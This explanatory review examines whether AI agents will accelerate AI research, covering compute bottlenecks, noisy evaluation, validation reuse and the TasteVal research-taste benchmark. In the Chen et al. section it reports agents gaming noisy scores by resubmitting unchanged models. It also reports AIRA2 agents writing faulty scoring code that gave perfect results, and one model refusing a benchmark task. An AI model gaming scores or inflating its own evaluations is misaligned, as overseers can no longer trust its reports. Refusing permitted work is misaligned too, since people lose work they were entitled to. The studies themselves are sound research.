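The table's rows differ enormously in the right-hand columns but very little in the left-hand ones. The value of ρ is therefore crucial for forecasts about millions of AI researchers, but matters much less for the commenter's forecast, which needs the rate of breakthroughs to double. Doubling the rate takes four times the labour at a ρ of 0 and about five times at −0.4. It becomes impossible only near the bottom of the range of estimates for ρ.

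Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide. The studies typically compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold increase is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers might become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. He thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because researchers have several ways to get more out of the same machines:

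- They can run smaller experiments and extrapolate from the results.
- They can design experiments better and stop unpromising ones early.
- Every gain in efficiency makes experiments cheaper. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same machines can run twice as many experiments on such models.
- Some improvements need few large experiments, such as better software for giving a model tools and breaking its work into steps.

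A sceptic can answer that small experiments are a poor substitute, and that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Efficiency gains don't increase this number if companies use them to train more capable models. Davidson replied that the number has probably fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. One reader questioned whether the number had fallen within individual companies, because a company that spends a hundred times as much on each new model can still devote half its training compute to 500 runs at a thousandth of full size. Davidson was not confident about the history either.

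Another reader objected that the formula treats labour and compute symmetrically, so if a shortage of compute severely limits what extra labour can achieve, a shortage of labour must limit extra compute in the same way. The compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour grew by only three or four. If ρ were well below 0, labour should have become such a tight bottleneck that extra compute was almost worthless, yet companies kept buying it. Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against the simple version of the formula. It is weaker against a version that replaces compute with the number of near-full-size experiments, because that number has changed much less.

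Davidson noted in the same discussion that experiments that have to happen in sequence would still limit progress. He doubted that this limit would be decisive, because in other sciences adding researchers has never stopped being worthwhile. Trammell's account offers a reason the past might be a poor guide here: human research teams grew slowly enough for methods of dividing up work to keep pace.

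Some evidence suggests that chips are currently in demand. In August 2026, OpenAI placed security restrictions on experiments with its Astra models, and over the following week the chip allocation for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%. Researchers evidently had other experiments worth running, because they moved other models' experiments onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

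### Where researchers expect the time to go

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They considered an extreme case in which 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each person at their company, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Most said the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queuing for compute.

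They expected that 900 times the labour would make progress roughly two to 20 times faster. The most cautious estimate was that three years of progress would take two years, and the most optimistic was that 60 years of progress would take three. The formula above gives a speed-up of 4.8 for a ρ of −0.4 and about ten for −0.2. Both fall within the range of estimates, so the interviews are compatible with both sides of the dispute. The sample was also tiny and came from the interviewers' own contacts, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

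The most useful distinction they drew was between small and large experiments. Coding usually takes longer than training in a small experiment, and the reverse is true of a large one. In the ten-day example, with coding ten times faster as before:

| Training time | Old cycle | New cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 5.5 days | 1.9 days | 2.9 |
| Five days | 10 days | 6.4 days | 1.56 |
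| Thirty days | 35 days | 31.4 days | 1.11 |

Faster coding therefore mostly adds small experiments. Their value depends on whether the results carry over to larger models. One interviewee cited reinforcement learning from human feedback as a case where they might not. The method works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved the much smaller GPT-2, so a laboratory that relied on small tests could have discarded it.

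The five disagreed most about whether abundant labour could make experiments themselves more efficient. Their estimates of how much faster the experimental part of a project would go ranged from 5% to fivefold if there were no bugs, and from 5% to tenfold if experiments were run at a smaller scale wherever possible. Some thought competent researchers already avoided bugs and kept experiments small nearly as well as anyone could. Another counted any experiment that turned out to address the wrong question as a bug, and thought that avoiding those would save a great deal.

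Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) objected that research would speed up many times over only if coding and efficient use of compute were all that held it back. It said researchers also depend on looking through data, building intuitions and sometimes launching a training run on a hunch. It predicted that AI tools would be good at rapid trial and error on narrow measures such as the loss, but less helpful with decisions like the one to train GPT-3. It also said companies had too little compute to let AI agents use billions of dollars' worth on their own ideas.

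### What has sped up so far

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the same months, so part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to give the agents.

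Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeed at 79% of these checks but fail 75% of the time on complex coding for inference (running a trained model). An agent that watches a training run frees a researcher for other work and may catch a crash early, but the run takes just as long.

OpenAI's researchers mostly use agents in parallel. In October, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of four or more agents running at once. Agents have also removed some waiting that the ten-day example leaves out. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, which OpenAI links to agents' skill at troubleshooting, and one team ended its office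 hours so it could work on other system improvements.

The commenter's calculation depends on experiments per researcher, and coding agents seem to have had little effect on that number. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) interprets OpenAI's November charts as showing that researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. A shortage of compute would explain the levelling out, as would a move to larger experiments or to work that agents do between experiments. OpenAI had warned in September that compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate would become the important bottlenecks.

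Anthropic's overall progress seems to have accelerated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Taken at face value, these figures imply that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which happens to match Greenblatt's estimate for tools that make engineers ten times more effective.

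The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding still counts against Interconnects' prediction that AI would bring no obvious acceleration, although Interconnects expected AI tools to help most with well-defined tasks.

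Grendel1209 took OpenAI's figures as evidence against METR's estimate. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI assistance had nearly doubled the pace at one company, the other should show a large effect too. But a company can progress faster without running more experiments if it learns more from each one or gets successful changes into its models sooner. If that happened, a forecast based on the number of experiments would have missed most of the acceleration.

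## How the evaluation of results limits what iteration can find

An experiment contributes to progress only if researchers draw the right conclusion from it. Most new ideas don't work and most tests are noisy, so some useless ideas pass and some good ones fail. Faster iteration produces more conclusions, both right and wrong, and if the speed comes from a weaker test, a larger share of them are wrong.

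### How many apparent successes are real

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas and 5% of them really work, about the rate Zhao and colleagues found by their strictest standard. The test passes 80% of the ideas that work and, by chance, 5% of those that don't.

- Of the 50 ideas that work, 40 pass.
- Of the 950 that don't, 47.5 pass on average.
- The share of apparent successes that are real is 40 / 87.5 = 46%.

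The test classifies 94% of the ideas correctly, but most of the ideas that pass are useless because useless ideas are far more common. If 20% of all the ideas worked, 80% of those that passed the same test would work. If only 1% worked, that share would fall to 14%. A laboratory's apparent successes will therefore become less reliable once it has used up its easy improvements, even if it tests as carefully as before.

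Suppose the laboratory shortens its training runs to test ideas faster, which cuts the detection rate from 80% to 30%. Only 15 real ideas pass, alongside the same 47.5 useless ones, so the share of passing ideas that are real falls to 24%.

| What the laboratory does | Real ideas that pass | Useless ideas that pass | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 1,000 ideas | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Tests 1,000 ideas with shorter runs | 15 | 47.5 | 24% |
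| Tests 1,000 ideas, then repeats the original test on those that pass | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Tests 10,000 ideas | 400 | 475 | 46% |

Ten times as many iterations yield ten times as many real successes, as the commenter's argument requires. But the share of apparent successes that are real stays at 46%, and the laboratory has 875 apparent successes to check instead of about 88. If each check needs a large training run or an experienced researcher's attention, and neither has become more plentiful, checking becomes the bottleneck. If the laboratory skips the checks, it adds 475 useless changes to the baseline it uses to judge later ideas.

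Repeating the test adds comparatively few runs, about 9%. It raises the share of passing ideas that are real to 93%, but it also rejects eight of the 40 real ideas. Repeating works only if the second test is independent of the first. A new seed removes the luck of the old one, but a programming error that inflated the first score will inflate the second too.

### What a better measure is worth

Researchers often want the best of many ideas, not every idea that passes a threshold. Put each idea's score and its true worth on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, an idea with a score of x has an expected worth of rx. The idea with the top score therefore has an expected worth of:

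r × expected best of n

With an r of 0.50 and the earlier values for the expected best (2.51 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000), the winner among 100 tested ideas is expected to be 1.25 standard deviations above the average idea, and the winner among 1,000 is expected to be 1.62 above it. Raising r to 0.65 while still testing 100 ideas gives 1.63, about the same improvement as testing ten times as many ideas.

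If r is low only because of random noise, repeated runs will raise it. An r of 0.50 means the noise variance is three times the variance in true worth, since r² = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging three runs per idea cuts the noise variance to a third, so r becomes 1 / √2, or 0.71. The winner among 100 ideas is then worth 1.77, so these 300 runs do better than running 1,000 ideas once each. Repeats don't help if the score consistently measures the wrong thing.

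Drug discovery has produced fewer new drugs per dollar even as testing has increased. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, although many steps in the research became far more efficient. For example, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s.

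Their model also assumes that a candidate drug's laboratory score and its eventual result in patients follow a joint normal distribution. Good candidates are rare, between one in 100 and one in 100,000. A company that screens more candidates can set a higher threshold for the ones it takes forward, and the model calculates the share of those that would succeed. Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation between score and result by 0.1 increased this share more than screening ten times as many candidates did. In some cases it could offset a 100-fold difference in the number screened. When the correlation was very low, even screening thousands of times more candidates barely helped.

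The best-of-n formula gives a similar tradeoff between r and the number of attempts. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the expected result slightly more than going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000. This is not independent support, because both calculations use the same distribution, but Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and got mostly similar results. They also hypothesized that the correlation may have fallen over time, though they gave no historical measurements of it. The laboratory models that best predicted results in patients would have led to good treatments, leaving researchers with the diseases whose models were poor. Unlike drug companies, machine-learning researchers can often check a small test against a larger one within weeks.

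In one direct comparison, making more attempts worked about as well as measuring each one better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied GEPA, a program that rewrites a language model's instructions, scores each version on a set of validation questions and returns the best. With the same budget of evaluations, GEPA could try 91 versions if it scored them on 16 questions, but only nine if it used 256. On a task of sorting questions by type, the instructions it chose improved accuracy on new questions by 18.5 points with the small set and 19.0 with the large one. By the formula, going from nine candidates to 91 raises the expected best by about two-thirds, so the larger set had to raise r by about as much for the results to match. A laboratory with a poor measure can sometimes compensate by trying more ideas, especially when it has tried few so far.

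### The winning score is too high

The idea with the best score usually has both merit and luck. If noise is the only problem with the evaluation, then on average a fraction r² of the winner's lead over the average idea is real, where r is the correlation between score and merit. With an r of 0.50, a quarter of the lead is real and the rest is luck. Testing more ideas increases the apparent lead but doesn't change these proportions.

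Hu and Tang measured this in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on the selection questions. Hu and Tang also scored versions on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the winner's real lead over the other versions was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. If the assumptions behind the formula hold, this corresponds to an r between 0.1 and 0.7.

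The errors built up over a run. By the end, the score the loop had been improving exceeded accuracy on the 600 questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The problem was worse when there was little left to improve. With 16 selection questions, a newer model that started with already good instructions appeared to gain 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but its real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other.

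An exaggerated score does harm only when it leads the loop to pick the wrong version, which happened often on the question-sorting task. Two models gained 10.5 and 6.4 points more in real accuracy with 256 selection questions instead of 16. On a set of school mathematics problems, the larger selection set made no clear difference, but no method achieved much there.

Hu and Tang also tried a version of the repeat test, in which a new version had to win on one half of the selection questions and then on the other. On average, real accuracy ended 1.6 points below that of the simple loop, a difference that could be chance. This is consistent with the 93% in the earlier example, because that repeat used new runs. Here, each half of the 16 questions was a weaker test, and the loop reused both halves in every round. Stricter acceptance rules also reject real improvements. On the question-sorting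 task, using a conventional 5% significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real gain.

Fresh questions were more useful for measuring a loop's real gain. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions required about a tenth more evaluation. With this check, the reported gain was no longer exaggerated on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take several hundred questions.

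### Whether repeated use wears out a validation set

Noise affects even a single comparison. Reusing a validation set adds another risk. Each decision depends on earlier scores, so researchers may gradually fit their methods to the quirks of that set.

If researchers fix a list of k models in advance and score them all on n validation examples, then with 95% confidence no model's measured accuracy is off by more than:

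√( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n )

With 5,000 examples, the limit is 1.9 percentage points for one model, 3.3 for 1,000 models and 4.2 for a million. A validation set therefore becomes less reliable very slowly as more models are tested, provided nobody uses the scores to decide what to try next. But researchers do use them that way. If an agent trains 700 models one after another and learns only whether each beat the best so far, there are 2^700 possible sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different final model. For that many models, the formula gives a limit of 22 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

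Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that researchers can reuse held-out data far more safely if they see it only through a program that limits what they learn. The number of questions their program could answer grew exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the researcher didn't overfit too many times. The guarantee is stronger when the answers can be described more briefly. If an agent makes 50 attempts and the answer is "better" at most seven times, there are relatively few possible sequences of answers, and the limit on overfitting for the last improvement is 4.7 points with 5,000 examples.

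Real benchmarks have held up better under reuse than the worst case suggests. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two collections of labelled images that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade, then tested models that had competed on the old sets. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. They concluded that the drop occurred because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old test sets had been reused.

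The risk is greater in routine tuning, which often relies on small datasets. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed large collections of runs in which software had searched for the best training settings. In about 60% of the runs where tuning had improved the test score at some point, the search did not later replace a better setting with a worse one because of a misleading validation score. In about 10%, the final setting did worse on the test data than the first one tried.

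AI research agents run long searches of this kind without supervision. A common test of these agents is MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that their agents would have won medals in these competitions 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they could have chosen their final entries by test score instead of validation score.

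The obvious explanation was that the agents had overfitted to their validation data by reusing it. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 of the competitions. In one version of the system, agents split the data and calculated their own scores, as earlier agents had done. In the other, the system kept one fixed split, hid the answers from the agents, calculated every score and used a separate set of examples to pick the final entry.

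| Average position among human competitors (100 is best) | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With reliable scores, the agents kept improving over two more days of search, but with unreliable ones they gained nothing. (The paper's estimate of the benefit of reliable scores is 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the table implies.) Hambardzumyan and colleagues blamed inconsistent measurement. Lucky splits made weak solutions look strong, and some agents wrote faulty scoring code that produced a perfect result, which no correctly scored solution could then beat. Overuse of the validation data does not seem to have been the main problem, because choosing the final entry with the heavily used examples worked nearly as well as choosing it with the unused ones.

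Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They ran agents for up to several hundred iterations on eight machine-learning tasks, from classifying images to training language models. The agents saw only scores, and their results on validation data stayed close to their results on unseen data in all eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far did just as well, so the agents that saw scores had not been relying on the fine detail.

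Bertran and colleagues tested whether the successes were real by having a language model summarise each winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, then giving the summary to a new agent that had never seen the validation data. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can name an optimiser and a model size, but it can't record the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

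The same agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the actual validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 recorded improvements, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. None of those 38 passed the summary test, this time with 128 tokens.

These findings are compatible with the large exaggerations Hu and Tang measured, because the validation sets differ so much in size. When a model's true accuracy is 70%, chance alone moves its score by about 11 points with 16 questions, three with 256 and less than one with 5,000. Faster iteration is therefore unlikely to make scores on a large, well-guarded validation set unreliable soon, but it can easily do so with a small one. Many important abilities have only small tests because each question takes hours to attempt.

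### Measures that point the wrong way

Noise of this size would rarely hide a breakthrough. A method that made training ten times more efficient at the scale tested would stand out from almost any noise. Researchers are more likely to miss a large advance when it doesn't change their proxy, the quick measure they use in place of the result that matters.

Small training runs are the most important proxy in AI research, but some gains appear only at scale. A new method might match the old one at the size of the test, then improve on it by a further factor of two with each tenfold increase in compute, much as the transformer did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. With 10,000 times the compute, its advantage would be a factor of 2^4, or 16, but the small test would show no gain. Repeating that test with more seeds would only make researchers more confident in the mistaken conclusion that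 the method is no better at scale.

Testing at a second size would help more. With ten times the compute, this method would show a twofold gain, and researchers could see that its advantage was growing. But they would have to use that much compute on an idea that had just failed. In a mild case of this, the change that did best in Zhao and colleagues' larger model had been within the noise in their smaller one.

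A proxy can also mislead at a single size. In the same study, a modest rise in the loss accompanied a 16-point fall on a test of practical tasks. In Scannell and Bosley's model, adding a second test can make decisions worse if that test agrees closely with the first but only weakly with the final result. Two small training runs that agree may both miss the same problem. In Scannell and Bosley's comparison of test sequences, finding each real success took 14 candidates with one test that had a correlation of 0.9, but 70 with three tests in a row that had correlations of 0.6.

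### Testing in stages

Laboratories can measure results more accurately with fewer runs if they repeat only the promising experiments. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2026) describes agents that design training methods for a simulated four-legged robot. Each experiment first runs with one seed, and two more runs follow only if the result looks promising. In the example at the start of this section, testing every idea with three seeds would take 3,000 runs. Giving two more runs only to the 87.5 ideas that pass the first test would reduce the total to 1,175.

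Screening ideas with a first test saves runs, but ten of the 50 good ideas fail it and are never tested again. A more lenient test would lose fewer. If it passed 90% of the good ideas and 20% of the useless ones, the laboratory would lose only five good ideas and would need 1,470 runs, still less than half of 3,000. Zhang and colleagues told their agents to be lenient in this way, skipping the extra seeds only after a very bad first result.

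Staging can also make weak tests useful. The shorter runs that gave a share of 24% look like a bad bargain, but suppose each costs a quarter as much as a full run:

1. For the price of 1,000 full runs, the laboratory tests 4,000 ideas, of which 200 work.
2. The short test passes 60 of the good ideas and 190 useless ones.
3. A full test of these 250 passes 48 good ideas and 9.5 useless ones, so 83% of the final successes are real.

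The staged approach uses as much compute in total as 1,250 full runs. With the same compute, full tests with one repeat would find about 37 good ideas and accept fewer useless ones. If a short run takes half the compute of a full one, the staged approach no longer has an advantage. It finds 24 good ideas, while full tests with a repeat would find 33 with the same compute.

To get an unbiased estimate of the size of a gain, researchers should use only the runs after the first, because luck in the first run is part of why they chose the idea. Testing ideas in small models first will miss a method that works only in large ones, unless the laboratory sends a few failed ideas on to the larger test anyway.

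To guard against reinterpreting results afterwards, Zhang and colleagues require an agent to record, before each experiment, what it expects and which result would prove it wrong. The agent can't edit this record once training starts. By these criteria, roughly three quarters of the agents' predictions failed. An agent that could rewrite its predictions might have reported many of those failures as successes.

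### Iteration with good measurement

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how much fast iteration can achieve when the measurements are good. They had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

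The agents reduced all ten behaviours. The top-scoring method for each also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. It trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a false statement or a true one. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

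For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scores, so some of its lead was luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct contest. The study is better evidence for the value of iteration, because agents with quick feedback did better than experienced people without any.

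The researchers measured each behaviour with three to five benchmarks. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

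Scores could still be misleading despite these precautions. In an extra experiment on sycophancy, the researchers accepted only unusually novel methods. The winning method scored better on the target benchmarks than the winner chosen without this requirement, but it did worse in longer conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

Some agents also tried to exploit the noise in the scores. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these resubmissions reached the top three for its behaviour, and its underlying method already worked.

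Similar methods may work on much stronger models. In an early trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set raised the model's score on an audit of the ten behaviours to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only those ten behaviours, so the scores are weak evidence about the models' overall safety.

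The approach depends on having a benchmark for the failure and getting a score quickly. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and measuring them reliably may then take many long runs. An agent that gets a score every half hour can try hundreds of methods in a week, but only two if each score takes three days.

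## Choosing which experiments to run

When a researcher can run only two experiments a week, the choice of experiments matters a great deal, and even weak judgement can help. Suppose, as before, that 5% of ideas work, and that a researcher screens ideas before testing them, keeping 60% of those that work and 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 ideas, this leaves 30 that work and 285 that don't, so 9.5% of experiments succeed instead of 5%. If there are enough ideas to screen, the same number of experiments then finds nearly twice as many that work, about the same gain as doubling the laboratory's speed.

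This judgement is part of research taste, which covers choosing problems worth solving, designing experiments and interpreting their results. *TastyBench*, a 2025 attempt to measure taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing the problem) from tactical taste (deciding how to tackle it). The commenter's forecast leaves taste out, because it treats each additional experiment by an established researcher as equal to the earlier ones.

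### How TasteVal measures taste

Tests of AI research agents usually measure research taste and programming skill together, since an agent with good ideas still fails if its code doesn't run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, either a person or the model under test, describes each experiment in words and interprets the result. The Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results without offering conclusions or suggestions.

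The benchmark's eight tasks cover work such as selecting training text, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, from Mandarin to Zulu, and has to pick the 500 million that will train a small model to the lowest average loss across the languages.

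Each attempt has a budget of 40 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a single AI chip) and ends after 120 hours even if some of that budget is left. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time, and thinking between experiments doesn't count toward the 40 hours. The Researcher sees a validation score after each submission, but not the test score that decides the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, giving each model six attempts at each task. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same budget and Coder as the models, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This slightly favours the experts, because it compares their best attempt with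 a model's average one.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's compute to reach a score / model's compute to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. In their example, the expert uses all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model reached after 20, so the multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. Weak models have multipliers below 1. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 7% of the 40-hour budget, or just under three hours, to match the score o1 reached in the full 40.

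This direct comparison fails for models far from human level. A model that quickly passes the expert's best score gets no credit for improving further. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare such models with a reference model of more similar ability, then convert the result into expert units.

### Faster to the same score, but not much further

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but its multiplier is nearly the same, 2.25, when every contestant is scored on the other seven.

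The table gives the results for some of the models. A final score of 0 matches a deliberately weak solution, and a score of 1 matches the best expert.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 24 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 46 |
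| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 37 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 85 |

Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before. Final scores have not accelerated in the same way, doubling every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) since 2023. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, for example, the multiplier rose about eightfold but the final score rose only 1.6-fold.

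Diminishing returns can explain the difference. Late in an attempt, a small improvement in the score takes a lot of extra compute, so a small lead in score can reflect a large gain in efficiency. If each doubling of compute adds 0.12 to a score of about 1, then working 2.3 times as efficiently is equivalent to 1.2 doublings and adds about 0.14, which matches Opus 5.5's lead over the experts.

The doubling time of 3.0 months therefore measures how quickly models get results that are already within reach. Final scores measure how far models get with a fixed budget, which matters more to someone waiting for a breakthrough. By that measure, models are improving at about the same pace as before, and the best one is 14% ahead of the best expert.

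### More runs or better ones

Researchers who proposed more experiments did not reliably do better. Opus 5.5 proposed half as many as the experts and did better, while GPT-4 proposed the most of any researcher in the table and did worst. These counts are rough because Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

A comparison of two setups avoids some of this problem. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 write and run its own code, with the same 40 GPU-hours. It made roughly three times as many training runs as when it worked through the Coder, so the average run must have been much shorter. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it used the Coder, a difference well within the noise. Working alone cut the cost of the models by about half, but made Opus 4.8 slightly more likely to chase chance improvements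 in the validation score.

The strongest experts measured the noise floor in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement below it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different seed. It also seldom stopped an experiment early unless it had a bug, while the experts cancelled about five per attempt.

Fable 5.1 still did at least about as well as the experts, which suggests that these habits were not decisive here. One reason may be that Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have low-noise scores. Skipping repeats does little harm when scores are reliable, but when measurements are noisier it would leave more of the false positives discussed in the previous section undetected.

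More thinking improved results more clearly than more experiments did. When Jaffe and Sherburn raised the reasoning effort of Opus 5.0 from low to maximum, its multiplier rose from 0.58 to 1.29, while the number of experiments rose by only about a fifth. In another version, the model had to keep generating tokens during each experiment until it had produced 200,000 or the experiment had finished. This version often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

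These results give some support to Davidson's view that abundant research labour can get more out of a fixed supply of machines. Opus 5.5's attempts cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so the model could do much more reasoning and still cost less than an expert. But the experiments on reasoning effort covered one model and small tasks, and the benefit of more reasoning may level off.

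### When nobody supplies the score

In real research, people often have to invent their own measure of success. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation data and didn't tell the models how submissions would be scored. The efficiency multiplier fell by more than half for both models, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

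The models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the final result poorly. Choosing a good proxy therefore also takes taste, and a researcher who chooses badly can run many experiments in the wrong direction. The experts never attempted this version, so we can't tell from it whether people would have lost less.

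### No inventions

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had a language model with web access compare 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, with the published literature and put each in one of four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed submissions combine published components in a new way.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one component.
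- Invented submissions contain a component that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 experiments was invented. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts, including failures, also found no inventions. But better attempts contained more composed and modified work, so models are moving beyond adjusting settings.

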